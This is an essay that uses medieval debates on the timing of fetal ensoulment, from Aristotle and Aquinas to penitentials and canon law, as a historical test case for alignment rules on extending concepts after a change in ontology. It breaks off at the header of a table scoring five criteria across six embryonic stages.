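# Testing rules for extending concepts against the history of ensoulment

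## What the test compares

Ensoulment, also called animation or hominization, is the moment at which a human fetus receives a rational soul. Most theologians and church lawyers of the medieval Latin West put it some weeks after conception, a position called delayed ensoulment. They used this date to decide whether killing a fetus was homicide, what penance an abortion required, and whether a priest could baptize a miscarried fetus. They had no microscopes and did not know that human egg cells existed, and much of what they believed about conception came from Aristotle.

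AI alignment, the field that works on making AI systems act on human values, has a similar problem. A system learns a concept from examples under one picture of the world, and then that picture improves. Suppose an AI system had learned "has a human soul" from medieval judgments and then learned modern embryology. How should it have applied the concept after that? Alignment researchers have proposed several rules for such situations. Embryology did change, and people spent centuries arguing over what to do with the old concept, so anyone can apply the rules to this case and compare the results with what later philosophers, churches, courts and regulators came to endorse. A rule scores well if its results match those later conclusions, whether or not the conclusions were right. The comparison therefore takes no side on abortion or embryo research.

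### Concepts that come apart

Concept extrapolation means extending a concept learned in one setting to a wider setting or a new ontology. An ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or an AI system uses to describe the world. Much of the work on concept extrapolation comes from Stuart Armstrong, formerly of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and later head of the company Aligned AI. *Concept Extrapolation*, a collection of posts on the Alignment Forum, gives the extreme example of defining "human beings" in terms of quantum fields, where the original concept might not make much sense.

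Concepts need extrapolating because of model splintering, in which features that always occurred together in the old model no longer do in the new one. A concept built on those features can then be extended in several ways. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023), a short primer with the same title as the posts, uses death as its example. Before the twentieth century, a stopped heart was a good definition of death because permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain came with it. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart without killing the patient. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. People have since changed the definition to brain death, and Franklin and colleagues expect it to change again if doctors ever learn to rebuild brains. Ensoulment raises the same difficulty at the start of life.

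Some concepts survive such a change almost intact. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 episode of a podcast on AI safety research, Armstrong gave the example of energy before and after relativity, which he said was not exactly the same thing but had a definite continuity. Newtonian kinetic energy is ½mv², for a mass m moving at speed v. In special relativity it is (γ − 1)mc², where c is the speed of light and γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). For a car on a motorway the two values differ by less than one part in a hundred trillion, so every old measurement stands, and physicists never had to choose among competing versions of the concept. In the vocabulary of the test, the relativistic formula is an extension of the old concept, which means a way of applying it in the new ontology that agrees with all the old verdicts (near enough, in this case).

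Armstrong's other examples are more complicated. Temperature has at least two successors: the physicist's quantity, which relates energy to entropy, and the felt difference between a hot day and a cold one. He thinks the air and fire of the ancient Greek theory of elements have no real successor. Daniel Filan, who was interviewing him, did not quite accept this, because people still agree about which of the stuff around them is air and which is water. So an old concept may have one successor, several, or arguably none, and nobody can tell which by looking at the old concept alone.

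Armstrong's example of a moral concept that was extended successfully is "all men are created equal", which he traces to votes for women. He granted that this outcome seems to contradict what the writers intended, yet he sees a relatively straight line from one to the other. The line looks straight in hindsight, but an AI system in 1776 that had learned "men" from how the signers applied the word would have had plenty of evidence for excluding women and enslaved people. The example counts as a success because nearly everybody now endorses the outcome. There is no such agreement about ensoulment, which makes the scoring messier but also makes it harder to choose a preferred outcome first and then construct a path to it.

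*Value generalisation Theory of Change* (Armstrong, 2026) gives another reason why values may be harder to extend than scientific concepts. Scientists can refine a concept, as they did with heat, or discard one that is no longer useful, as they did with vitalism, the doctrine that living things depend on a special life force. A system with the goal of avoiding human suffering cannot discard "suffering" without replacing it. The soul has features of both kinds of concept. Embryologists do not need it to explain how a fetus grows, but a judge or confessor who used to ask whether the soul had arrived still has to decide the case, and must base the decision on some property. Armstrong adds that unlimited observation would not settle such choices, because they are partly moral. If he is right, further discoveries about embryos will not be enough to determine which property to use.

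He briefly addressed this subject on AXRP. He said fundamental human rights have been relatively easy to extend in the modern world because the division between what is human and what is not is relatively clear, and that ambiguous areas "like fetuses and embryos" are where "you get some of the biggest fighting". He then discussed Neanderthals, and what human rights would look like if a differently intelligent humanoid species were still around in large numbers. For such cases he suggested either drawing the boundary generously or not allowing the edge cases to exist. The second option doesn't help with embryos, because every pregnancy passes through all the ambiguous stages.

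### What a soul was supposed to be

In *On the Soul*, Aristotle describes a soul as whatever makes a living thing alive, and alive in its particular way. He distinguishes three kinds. Plants have only a nutritive soul, which accounts for feeding, growth and reproduction. Animals have a sensitive soul, which adds perception and desire to these powers. Among earthly creatures, only human beings have a rational soul, which adds thought to them all.

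In this theory, a soul cannot be joined to just any body. Aristotle called the soul the form of a natural body that has organs and is capable of life. He wrote that if an eye were an animal, sight would be its soul. Sight needs an eye that can see, and an eye carved in stone is an eye in name only. Medieval writers applied this idea to the fetus. They argued that the rational soul is the form of a suitably organized human body, so it cannot be present until such a body exists. Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian whose version became the best known, held that the embryo has first a nutritive soul and then a sensitive one. God finally creates the rational soul, which replaces the earlier souls and takes over their powers.

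People could not observe a soul's arrival, but they could see whether a miscarried fetus had a human shape and organs (the old distinction between formed and unformed), and a pregnant woman could report quickening, the first movement she felt. On Aristotle's account, shape and movement came at about the same time, so a writer who relied on him had little reason to say which one mattered.

The date of ensoulment mattered because other rules depended on it. Homicide is the killing of a human being, and on this theory a body without a rational soul was not yet one. Abortion before ensoulment was still a sin, often a grave one, but many authorities classed it apart from homicide and set a lighter penance. Only a human being could receive baptism, which theologians of the period generally thought necessary for salvation. A priest who wrongly withheld it from a miscarried fetus that was still alive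 might, by his own beliefs, have kept a child out of heaven, a worse error than misusing the sacrament by giving it wrongly. This report calls a single judgment on a particular case, such as "killing an unformed fetus is not homicide", a verdict.

### What embryology adds

A toy problem that Armstrong described on AXRP illustrates the role of the new science. A classifier is given pictures of one digit above another, with two zeros labelled "zero" and two ones labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but the labels fit hundreds of other features equally well, such as the upper left curve of a zero. More labelled pictures of the same kind do not rule out any of these features. Unlabelled pictures help if they include many zeros above ones and ones above zeros, because they show that the top and bottom digits are the features that vary independently.

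Modern embryology dates the appearance, one by one, of features that medieval observers could not separate, but like that unlabelled batch, it has no labels for which embryos have souls. The test applies five criteria to six cases, dated from fertilization. A criterion here is the property that is supposed to make a verdict correct. The five are: the embryo's own power of development, settled individuality, organ form, felt movement, and the organs needed for thought.

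| Case | State of development | Criterion first met |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | One fertilized cell | Own power of development |
| Day 5 | A hollow ball of one or two hundred cells, not yet implanted in the womb | None new |
| Day 16 | The body's main axis has appeared, and splitting into identical twins is practically over | Settled individuality |
| Day 60 | Recognizably human shape, with the main organs begun | Organ form |
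| Week 17, movement felt | The woman notices the fetus moving | Felt movement |
| Week 24 | Nerve fibres are beginning to connect the senses to the cerebral cortex | Organs needed for thought |

The dates are rounded, and a biologist could dispute several of the pairings. Week 24 is the least certain, since it depends on how much of a brain thinking requires. Day 5 adds no new criterion, but it is included because fertility clinics freeze embryos at about that age and researchers want to use them. Medieval judges had no verdict on anything like these embryos.

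### The four rules

An extension rule is a procedure for choosing among extensions, combining them, or postponing the choice. A system with several possible extensions of "has a human soul" can extend conservatively, choosing actions that are tolerable under every extension not yet ruled out. It can detect that the concept has splintered and choose the most natural extension, roughly the simplest one that fits the old verdicts. It can ask its principal, the person or body whose values it should serve and whom it can consult. Or it can keep every consistent extension and report where they disagree.

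Armstrong does not claim to know which approach is best. In the AXRP interview he listed relying on human feedback, taking the simplest solution at each step, and starting from people's meta-preferences (their preferences about what their preferences should be like), and said that some of these might break immediately. He called the matter far more experimental than theoretical. He also made only modest claims for two of the rules tested here. He described conservative combination as "more a placeholder than a full method" and asking the human as a practical stopgap for current systems, so a poor result for either rule would not refute him.

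The test is easier than the real task in one important respect, because a human author has already written the list of five criteria, drawing on several centuries of other people's arguments. Armstrong thinks that getting the right extrapolation onto the list of candidates is one of the bigger challenges, and that most of the work is done once it is there. An AI system starting from the medieval verdicts would have had to come up with "settled individuality" on its own, and the test cannot measure whether any rule would have helped it do so.

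Nobody seems to have published a run of this test. The closest work is *ProgressGym* (2024), a framework for studying moral progress with 38 gigabytes of historical text, dating from 1221 to 2022, and eighteen language models for successive centuries. It is designed to let alignment methods learn how moral beliefs change, and to check those methods by having them predict later periods from earlier ones. Like the present test, *ProgressGym* uses later history in place of an answer key, but it covers moral change in general, while this test concerns how one concept should be extended after one change in the science. This report therefore assembles the test from alignment research on concept extrapolation and from historical and philosophical work on the soul of the fetus.

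### The order of work

The first question is whether the medieval verdicts underdetermine the criterion, so that several criteria fit them equally well. If only one fits, the new embryology changes some dates and no special rule is needed. If several fit, the second question is which rule gives results that later reasoners endorsed.

Armstrong divides the general task into recognising that a situation is unfamiliar in a way that bears on values, establishing which features should count there, and making a good decision. The work follows roughly that order after gathering the evidence. It collects the verdicts and checks the five criteria against them, then applies the formal definition of splintering to the change in embryology, and finally tests each remaining rule on the same six cases. Aquinas's own principle needs separate treatment because some of his modern followers argue that it leads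 to ensoulment at conception once modern embryology replaces Aristotle's. If that argument works, ensoulment looks more like energy than like temperature, and a rule that keeps several extensions open is needlessly cautious.

Finally, each rule is scored against the positions that churches, courts and regulators adopted, which are an imperfect standard. Several of these bodies had read the medieval texts, so their agreement with a rule that starts from the same texts is weaker evidence than it looks. The law, medicine and the position of women changed between the thirteenth century and the twenty-first, as well as embryology. And whoever scores the rules already knows how the history went. The scores will fill one small illustrative table, and a difference of a single case between two rules should not count for much.

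## Collecting the medieval verdicts on ensoulment

An AI system learning "has a human soul" from medieval judgments would have had to extract yes-or-no labels from theological arguments, tariffs of penance, church laws and advice on baptism, which people wrote for different purposes and often copied from one another. The verdicts in these sources concern three different questions: whether a rational soul is present (metaphysical), whether killing the fetus is homicide (penal), and whether a priest may baptize it (sacramental). The answers usually agreed, but a learner that treated every verdict as a statement about the soul would make mistakes.

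### What medieval writers believed about conception

Most of the verdicts rested on Aristotle's theory. In *On the Generation of Animals* he describes semen entering the uterus and giving form to a secretion from the woman, which contains all the parts of the body potentially but none actually. In *Aquinas on Human Ensoulment, Abortion and the Value of Life*, Haldane and Lee (2003) describe the view, which lasted from antiquity into the early modern period, that menstrual fluid solidified under the father's influence and in due course formed a recognizable human figure, which the rational soul then joined.

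Without the ovum, the theory had no event like fertilization, in which two cells fuse and a new organism begins to develop by itself. It held that conception began several weeks of shaping by the father through his semen.

Aquinas worked this out in detail in the second book of *Contra Gentiles*, which he wrote in the early 1260s. He thought that semen contains a frothy "vital spirit" with a formative power, and that this power builds the body on behalf of the father's soul. He argued that the embryo could not build itself because none of its own powers could do the work. Nutrition turns food into more of a body that already exists. Growth changes a body's size but not its form. Reproduction belongs to complete beings, and neither sensation nor thought builds organs. He therefore attributed the work to the father, so on his account an embryo does not need a rational soul of its own to direct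 its development.

But the embryo was plainly alive, and Aquinas had to explain how. He denied that it lived by its mother's soul, because feeding and sensing require a power within the thing that does them. He also denied that the semen contained a complete soul that was inactive only for lack of organs. He argued that a soul is the act of a body with organs, and that if semen already had a rational soul, every emission without conception would multiply souls. In another theory, one soul improved from plant to animal to human as the organs developed. He objected that a form of this kind arrives all at once, and that a soul that had grown out of the body would die with it. His own answer, here and later in the *Summa Theologiae*, was a succession of souls, each perishing when the next arrives.

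The usual dates go back to Aristotle's *The History of Animals*. He reports that a male fetus first moves at about the fortieth day and a female at about the ninetieth, and that the embryo, until then a fleshlike mass, begins to separate into distinct parts at about this period. He writes that a male miscarried at forty days holds together in a membrane if placed in cold water, and that the embryo inside is the size of a large ant, with its limbs, eyes and penis clearly visible. A female miscarried in the first three months, he says, usually has no distinct parts. He warns that there are many exceptions and that his account should not be taken as exact. The chapter does not mention a soul. Aristotle discusses the order of souls in *On the Generation of Animals*, where the human soul comes last because what is peculiar to a species appears at the end of development.

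Later writers turned the rough dates for movement and limbs into dates for the soul. Vanden Bout (2013), in *Thomas Aquinas and the Generation of the Embryo*, thinks Aquinas was referring to this chapter in his early commentary on the *Sentences*, the standard theology textbook of the time. According to Jones, in *The appeal to the Christian tradition*, Aquinas also mentioned Augustine's figure of forty-six days and did not commit himself to either. A quotation in New Advent's *The mode and order of Christ's conception* shows that Augustine took his figure from a verse in John's Gospel rather than from looking at fetuses. The verse says the Temple took forty-six years to build, and Augustine read the Temple as a symbol of Christ's body.

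If Aristotle's figures date the arrival of the rational soul, a male fetus has one from the fortieth day and a female fetus only from the ninetieth. Nobody could reliably tell the sex of a fetus in the womb, so between those days a confessor who followed the figures could not have known whether a fetus had a rational soul.

### Whether a soul was present

Some Christians placed ensoulment at conception, and this view predates the Christian view that it is delayed. Around the year 200, Tertullian, a Latin writer from North Africa, held that soul and body begin together at conception and that the child's soul derives from its parents. Donceel, in *Immediate Animation and Delayed Hominization*, finds that the Greek Fathers also generally placed ensoulment at conception, though Theodoret, a fifth-century bishop, disagreed. The few Latin Fathers who discussed the matter after Tertullian mostly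 preferred a later date. One historian whom Donceel cites thought they were reacting against Tertullian and separated ensoulment from conception to stress that God, not the parents, creates the soul. Donceel notes that the historian gave no proof of this.

Anselm, archbishop of Canterbury around 1100, argued from the fate of unbaptized souls, not from the embryo's body, that the rational soul arrives after conception. He thought that an unbaptized soul could not be reconciled with Christ, so if the rational soul arrived at conception, every embryo that died soon afterwards would be another soul damned forever. He found this too absurd to accept. His argument is a reason to reject conception as the time of ensoulment, but it doesn't support any particular later date.

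Aquinas did have a positive reason, which was that the rational soul needs a suitably organized body. Jones takes this to mean a body whose organs, including the brain, have all formed. Donceel goes further and requires a brain developed enough for imagination and memory, but admits that Aquinas did not spell out his doctrine in that much detail. So even Aquinas, the most explicit of these writers, left some doubt about which organs he meant.

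Interpreters also disagree about what a "no" from Aquinas implies. Most think he regarded the embryo as human only once the rational soul had arrived, but Vanden Bout argues that he regarded it as human before then. If she is right, we cannot treat his verdicts about the rational soul as verdicts about whether the embryo was human.

Christ's body is the most unusual case in this group. The creed states that the Son of God was conceived, and Aquinas inferred that Christ's body had a rational soul from the first instant. Aquinas also held that an unformed body could not receive a rational soul, so he concluded that the Holy Spirit, whose power is infinite, formed the whole body in an instant, after which it only had to grow.

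Aquinas's replies to two objections help show what he thought mattered. The first objection cited Pope Leo the Great, who had written that Christ's animation did not begin differently from that of other men. Aquinas replied that the same rule applied to everyone, since the soul always comes as soon as the body has its form, and that only the timing differed. The second objection was that a body on its first day would be far smaller than other bodies at their animation. He replied that the soul needs a suitable quantity of matter but that the amount can vary, and that Christ's body was already large enough for the soul of a small man. Of all the verdicts, his verdict on Christ comes closest to an experiment, because it supposes a body that has human form without the usual weeks of development.

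Maximus the Confessor, a seventh-century Greek monk, drew the opposite conclusion from the same case. He argued that Christ had a soul from conception and was like other people in everything except sin, so other people must have one from conception too. Both men were certain that Christ had a soul from conception, but they disagreed about whether he was an exception.

### Whether killing the fetus was homicide

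The penal verdicts begin with Exodus 21, which concerns men who are fighting and strike a pregnant woman, so that she miscarries. In the Hebrew text, the offender pays a fine if there is no further "mischief" and gives life for life if there is. Jewish translators in Alexandria rendered the passage into Greek in the third century BCE, making the penalty depend on whether the fetus was fully formed. Sefaria's *The Biblical Law of Miscarriage* translates the Greek as requiring a fine if the child comes out "not fully formed" and life for life if it is fully formed. Kugel (2015), in *What does the Torah say about abortion*, explains the wording as the translators' interpretation of "no mishap", a phrase over which ancient readers disagreed.

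Augustine, who used an old Latin Bible that followed the Greek, concluded that killing an unformed fetus was not homicide in the full sense. He reasoned that flesh without form has no sensation, so nobody can yet speak of a living soul in it. Jerome's translation of Exodus followed the Hebrew, which left out the distinction between formed and unformed fetuses. But he accepted the distinction in a letter that Donceel quotes, where he wrote that people do not count the killing as homicide until the scattered elements have taken on an appearance and limbs.

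Basil of Caesarea, whose rules became the basis of church law in the Greek East, refused to distinguish between formed and unformed fetuses. He wrote that "with us there is no nice enquiry as to its being formed or unformed", and called a woman who purposely destroyed her unborn child at any stage a murderer. But he gave her ten years of penance, half his usual penalty for murder. Jones attributes the difference to leniency towards the women, not to doubt that they had committed homicide. The length of a penance is therefore an unreliable guide to whether its author thought a human being had died.

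This makes the penitentials harder to interpret. These handbooks told confessors what penance to set, and several from Ireland and England graded the penance for abortion by the age of the fetus. The *Penitential of Theodore*, named after a seventh-century archbishop of Canterbury, set one year for abortion before the fortieth day and three years, the standard penance for murder, for abortion after it. The *Old Irish Penitential*, from the early ninth century, set three and a half years once the pregnancy had become established, seven if the flesh had formed, and fourteen if the soul had entered. It apparently allowed that a fetus could have formed flesh but no soul. Jones suggests that the steps may simply reflect the difference between formation and quickening.

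Medieval canon law, the law of the Western church, contained differing verdicts on whether early abortion was homicide. A man who had caused the death of a human being, even by negligence, could not become a cleric. In 1211 Pope Innocent III ruled that this bar applied to a man who had caused an abortion only if the fetus was animated. The *Decretals* of Gregory IX, which contains his ruling, also includes a canon that treats both early abortion and the taking of "poisons of sterility" as homicide for some purposes. A contraceptive potion kills no fetus, so this canon can hardly depend on a soul being present. Jones also cites a letter by Pope Stephen V, reproduced in medieval law collections, that calls anyone who destroys what is conceived in the womb a murderer.

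Haldane and Lee count only three places in Aquinas's more than eight and a half million words where he mentions aborting a pregnancy, always in connection with something else. In one of them, a discussion of accidental killing, he concludes that a man who strikes a pregnant woman is guilty of homicide if she or the "animated" fetus dies, because the blow was unlawful and death is its natural result. The verse from Exodus he quotes there mentions only the woman's death. He added the animated fetus himself, presumably from the legal and theological tradition, since his Latin Bible did not distinguish between animated and unanimated fetuses.

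### Whether a priest could baptize it

In another of the three places, Aquinas asks whether anyone may cut open a pregnant woman to baptize a child in danger of dying in the womb. He says no, because this would kill the mother, and evil must not be done so that good may come of it. He would rather let the infant perish. If the mother dies first and the child is still alive, he says someone should open her body and baptize the child.

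Suppose a woman in her seventh month of pregnancy is dying. On the metaphysical question, Aquinas would say that her fetus has a rational soul. On the penal question, a man who killed it by striking her would be guilty of homicide. On the sacramental question, nobody may reach it to baptize it while she is alive, but somebody should after she dies. The answer about baptism changes from no to yes within minutes, though the fetus has not changed. A system that learned only from the answers about baptism might wrongly conclude that a fetus gains its soul when its mother dies.

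### The twelve verdicts

The table below is the training set for the test. It stops with Aquinas, who died in 1274, and includes Aristotle and the Greek Exodus because the Latin writers relied on them, directly or through others. It leaves out Basil, Maximus and the other Greeks who placed ensoulment at conception or ignored formation. This choice affects the result, because a system that learned the concept from those Greeks would have had no later date to reconsider when embryology changed. The change caused problems for the Latin concept, which did have a later date.

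| Author or text | Case | Judgment | Stated reason | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aristotle, 4th century BCE | Any human embryo | In *On the Generation of Animals*, the human soul comes last; in *The History of Animals*, first movement and distinct parts come at about 40 days (male) or 90 (female), with no mention of a soul | What is peculiar to a species appears at the end of development | Metaphysical |
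| Greek Exodus, 3rd century BCE | Miscarriage after a blow | A fine if the fetus is unformed, life for life if formed | None | Penal |
| Augustine, early 5th century | The same blow | Killing an unformed fetus is not full homicide | Unformed flesh has no sensation, so no living soul | Penal, with a metaphysical reason |
| *Penitential of Theodore*, 7th century | Abortion | One year of penance before day 40, three years after | Age of the fetus | Penal |
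| *Old Irish Penitential*, early 9th century | Abortion | Three and a half, seven or fourteen years | Pregnancy established, flesh formed, or soul entered | Penal |
| Anselm, about 1100 | Embryo that dies soon after conception | No rational soul | Otherwise each such death would damn a soul | Metaphysical |
| Innocent III, 1211 | A man who has caused an abortion | He cannot become a cleric if the fetus was animated | The bar is for causing a human death | Penal |
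| *Decretals*, 1234 | Early abortion or a sterility potion | Homicide for some purposes | No claim about a soul | Penal |
| Aquinas, 1260s | Ordinary embryo | Nutritive soul, then sensitive, then rational | A soul is the act of an organic body | Metaphysical |
| Aquinas, 1270s | Christ's body | Rational soul at the first instant | The body had its full form at once | Metaphysical |
| Aquinas, 1270s | A blow kills the fetus | Homicide if the fetus was animated | The act was unlawful and death its natural result | Penal |
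| Aquinas, 1270s | Child in danger inside a living mother | Do not open the mother to baptize it | Opening her would kill her | Sacramental |

The texts of Aristotle, the Greek Exodus and Aquinas are available in translation, but the rows on penance and church law depend largely on Jones's summaries. Jones also has a side in the modern debate. He wrote a submission to a House of Lords committee for a Catholic bioethics centre and argues that the tradition gives no precedent for embryo experiments. Donceel, who had the opposite aim, wanted to revive delayed ensoulment. Both agree that delayed ensoulment was the prevailing view among the great medieval theologians, so that point is fairly secure.

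Only one row is purely sacramental, which is too few to support a pattern. Islamic law is missing, although its jurists also set dates, usually 40 or 120 days. English common law is missing too. Some of its jurists treated abortion as an offence only after quickening, but Jones points out in *Aquinas as an advocate of abortion?* that "quick with child" could simply mean pregnant with a living child, which makes that evidence less clear.

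### How many of them are independent

The twelve verdicts draw on shared sources, so they should not be counted as twelve separate pieces of evidence. Jones traces the distinction between formed and unformed fetuses from Greek medical writers and Aristotle into the Greek translation of Exodus, then into the old Latin Bible and the sermons and commentaries that drew on it. Church lawyers took it from Augustine and others, and English common lawyers took it from church law. Jewish and Christian writings from just before Islam also contained the distinction, so he finds it unsurprising that similar ideas appear in the Quran and the hadith, the reported sayings of Muhammad. Adding rows to the table for Muslim jurists or English judges would therefore add little evidence.

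Some repetitions are almost word for word. In his twelfth-century *Sentences*, Peter Lombard says that God creates and infuses the soul once the body has formed, and Donceel notes that Lombard uses the terms of Gennadius of Marseille, who wrote some seven centuries earlier. An anonymous writer of late antiquity took the fine in the Greek Exodus as proof that there is no soul before form, turning a penal verdict into a metaphysical one. Readers long believed that Augustine had written the work, so a derivative argument acquired his authority.

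Augustine himself was much less definite. Jones describes him as deeply sceptical about when the soul arrives, and he never ruled out that it comes from the parents and is present from conception. People still attribute dates to him. In 2008 Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, said his answer was three months, while Lisa Jardine, the new chair of Britain's fertility regulator, said it was when the baby kicked, at seventeen weeks.

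On a generous count, four of the twelve rows are independent evidence about when the soul arrives. Aristotle's is one because, as Donceel says, the question seems to have first come up in his works, though he gave an order of souls and not a date. Anselm's is another because his argument does not rely on formation. The Greek Exodus may be partly independent, if the translators were solving a puzzle in the Hebrew and not just applying Greek medicine. The fourth is the *Old Irish Penitential*, whose three stages do not match Aristotle's or those of the Greek Exodus, although Jones finds something similar in Hippocratic writings and the Talmud. Theodore's forty days and Innocent's "animated" seem to repeat older standards.

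Aquinas's verdicts are harder to weigh. Jones calls him very conventional for a theologian of his day on the timing of ensoulment, so his agreement with Aristotle adds little. His extension of the inherited rule to Christ's body is better evidence of his criterion than ten more authors repeating forty and ninety days, because applying a principle to a new case shows which feature a writer thinks it is about. In that case, Aquinas kept the link between soul and form and gave up the usual number of days.

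### Sin without homicide

Abortion was generally forbidden even before ensoulment. Christian writers had condemned it from the beginning, and the early councils set long penances for it at any stage of pregnancy. A council at Ancyra in 314 set a penance of ten years and called this lenient, since an earlier rule had excluded the woman from communion until her death. Haldane and Lee say that for Aquinas, an abortion before animation would have amounted to the sin of contraception, which he also considered grave.

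There was an exception, and it did depend on ensoulment. Antoninus, a fifteenth-century archbishop of Florence, followed an earlier Dominican, John of Naples, in holding that ending a pregnancy before ensoulment was permissible to save the mother's life, because it was not strictly homicide. He thought it so close to homicide that no lesser reason could justify it. After ensoulment, he did not allow it even to save her.

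Antoninus also ruled that when nobody could tell whether the soul had arrived, the embryo must not be harmed. Silvester Prieras (d. 1523), another Dominican, told confessors that if it was unclear whether an aborted fetus had been ensouled, they should have the penitent confess the greater sin and impose the punishment for the lesser one.

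## Checking whether the verdicts fix one criterion

We can check whether the verdicts fix a single criterion by listing the properties that might have made them correct, removing any that contradicts a verdict, and counting how many remain.

### How the elimination works

Four of the twelve verdicts cannot rule out any criterion. The canon in the *Decretals* contains no claim about a soul, and Aquinas's ruling against opening a living mother is about killing her. Innocent III's ruling and Aquinas's discussion of the blow both depend on whether the fetus was "animated" but do not specify when that happens, so they are equally consistent with every criterion. That leaves eight verdicts, several of which repeat one another.

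The test also applies each criterion to the facts as the judge believed them. Medieval judges were wrong about much of embryology, so a criterion can fit a verdict given the judge's beliefs but not given the actual facts. If a magistrate convicts an innocent man on false testimony, we learn what the magistrate counts as guilt from the evidence he believed, not from what the man did. Similarly, we learn from a verdict of "no soul" that the judge thought the embryo lacked the crucial property, though he may have been mistaken. An extension can therefore reverse an old verdict about a real embryo and still fit the judge's criterion.

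The result would differ if a learner instead kept the medieval labels on real embryos, whatever the judges had believed about them. The criteria of own power and settled individuality would fail, because real embryos have both at a stage that medieval writers called unformed and soulless. Felt movement and the organs needed for thought would fail because both are missing at day 60, when a male fetus already counted as ensouled. Organ form would survive only if the learner dismissed the ninety-day date for females as an error, since female embryos take human shape as early as male ones. Anyone who prefers this stricter method should expect either organ form or no criterion to survive. Its drawback is that the learner must keep a verdict even after discovering that it rested on a mistake.

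### Elapsed time

The simplest candidate is age, but age alone doesn't fit all the verdicts. The *Penitential of Theodore* drew its line at the fortieth day, and a learner who had only that book could reasonably conclude that the soul arrives at a fixed age. But writers who followed Aristotle's figures gave different verdicts for a male and a female fetus at day 60, and Haldane and Lee read one early passage of Aquinas as doing the same. Setting the date at forty days for males and ninety for females would make the criterion fit most ordinary cases.

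The case of Christ is a counterexample even to the repaired version. Aquinas held that Christ's body was fully formed at once and had a rational soul from that moment. In the translation on New Advent, he explains why this didn't take the usual forty days by arguing that a more powerful agent can prepare matter faster. On this view, the forty days reflect how fast a father's semen works and are not a requirement for having a soul.

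The same case counts against two other candidates. The first is that a body must have the lower souls before it can receive the rational one. Aristotle's view that a man is first a living thing, then an animal and only then a man might suggest this, and one objection cited it. Aquinas replied that the view holds for other people because nature prepares their bodies in stages, and that Christ's body needed no stages. The second candidate is a fixed size, but Aquinas allowed the amount of matter to vary and thought that taller men have larger bodies when the soul arrives.

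An unusual case can rule out a criterion only if it separates features that occur together in ordinary pregnancies. In a passage that Vanden Bout discusses, Aquinas also argued that Mary could not have been made holy before she had a rational soul, because only a rational soul can receive grace. But he assumed that her body had developed in the ordinary way, with form and age advancing together, so this verdict doesn't rule out any criterion. The verdict on Christ does more than all the penitentials to rule out elapsed time, but it is one author's opinion about a miracle, which is weak grounds for rejecting a criterion.

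### The five criteria

Organ form fits the most verdicts with the least difficulty. The Greek Exodus and Augustine both draw the line at formation. The criterion explains why the dates differed by sex, since Aristotle thought that a female's parts took longer to appear, and it gives the right answer for Christ. Eberl (2005), in *Aquinas's Account of Human Embryogenesis and Recent Interpretations*, quotes Aquinas's bluntest statement of this criterion, that a body cannot receive the soul before it has organs "in any way whatever". Two texts are harder to reconcile with it. The *Old Irish Penitential* puts the soul at a stage after the flesh has formed, and Augustine's reason concerns sensation, so he may have cared about form only as a sign that the fetus could feel.

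Felt movement fits Aristotle's figures about equally well. It also explains the third stage of the Irish text, if Jones is right that this stage may reflect quickening. It suits the English common-law verdicts better than the theological ones, since a court could ask a woman whether she had felt the fetus move but could not inspect the fetus. For Aquinas, movement does not show that the rational soul is present, because the sensitive soul already brings sensation and the power to move. Vanden Bout quotes his remark that an infant in the womb can use its sense of touch before it has received the rational soul. Aquinas's verdict on Christ, taken strictly, also contradicts this criterion, because Mary would have felt nothing at the first instant of Christ's conception. The criterion stays on the list because a learner with only court records would never see that verdict.

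The criterion that an embryo has a rational soul once it has its own power of development fits the verdicts only because medieval writers placed the power to form organs in the semen. The criterion has to mean that the embryo directs its own development, with no outside agent still shaping its organs. Feeding and growing would not be enough, because Aquinas thought the embryo did both from the start. He believed that the semen built the organs, so an embryo without organs did not yet direct its own development and, by this criterion, had no rational soul. The criterion also fits the case of Christ's body, because Aquinas attributed its growth after the first instant to Christ's own soul.

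The criterion may not quite fit Aquinas's account of when the embryo takes control of its development. In a passage that Haldane and Lee quote, Aquinas says that the embryo's sensitive soul begins to perfect its own body by nourishment and growth, while the power in the semen ends when the semen dissolves. If the embryo already directs its development at that stage, the criterion puts the rational soul slightly too early. Modern embryology raises a larger difficulty. If a learner keeps the criterion but drops the belief about semen, the answer for the earliest embryo changes from no to yes.

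Settled individuality remains a possible criterion mainly because none of the twelve verdicts concerns an embryo that might still split into twins. The criterion has some basis in the tradition, since Aquinas adopted the definition of a person as an "individual substance of a rational nature" from Boethius, a Roman philosopher of the early sixth century. One argument also gives the right dates. As Eberl explains, Aquinas thought that a thing's identity depends on its form, so when an embryo exchanges a plant-like soul for an animal-like one, the first embryo ceases to exist and another takes its place. The individual that will become the adult therefore begins with the rational soul. But this argument makes the individual settled because the soul has arrived, so settled individuality can't be the criterion for the soul's arrival. A learner that saw only the verdicts would not notice this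 problem.

The criterion of having the organs needed for thought fits Aquinas's theory of the mind better than it fits his dates for ensoulment. He held that people think by abstracting from images that the senses supply, and he concluded, in a passage Eberl cites, that the rational soul should be joined to a body suited to sensation. But a body at forty or ninety days can hardly be ready to think, and Haldane and Lee doubt that Aquinas believed it was. Robert Pasnau, whom they criticize, suggests that Aquinas set the boundary generously out of respect for human life. Haldane and Lee reply that there is no evidence of this and that he simply took the dates from Aristotle.

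A weaker version of the criterion requires only the beginnings of the organs. A review in *America*, a Catholic magazine, calls this "an incipient brain", which an observer could expect to see in a male embryo by about the fortieth day. Aquinas did allow a soul to be present before it used its powers. In *Of The Production Of Man From Man As To The Soul*, a question from his *Summa Theologica*, he says that the nutritive soul is at first present without acting, as the sensitive soul is in someone asleep.

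Aquinas made a similar allowance for John the Baptist, who leapt in his mother's womb according to Luke's Gospel. Ambrose, a fourth-century bishop, had written that the spirit of life was not yet in John at that point. According to Vanden Bout, Aquinas suggested that Ambrose meant either breath or the soul's "manifest and complete operations". Under the second interpretation, John could have had a soul that did not yet show all it could do. The verdicts are therefore consistent with a criterion that requires the organs needed for thought, but not with one that requires actual thinking.

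### The six cases

Given medieval beliefs, the five criteria could all place ensoulment in roughly the same weeks, so ordinary pregnancies did little to distinguish between them. The criteria lead to very different verdicts when applied to the facts as we now know them. In the table, 1 means ensouled and 0 means not ensouled.

| Criterion | Day 1 | Day 5 | Day 16 | Day 60 | Week 17, movement felt | Week 24 |
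|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
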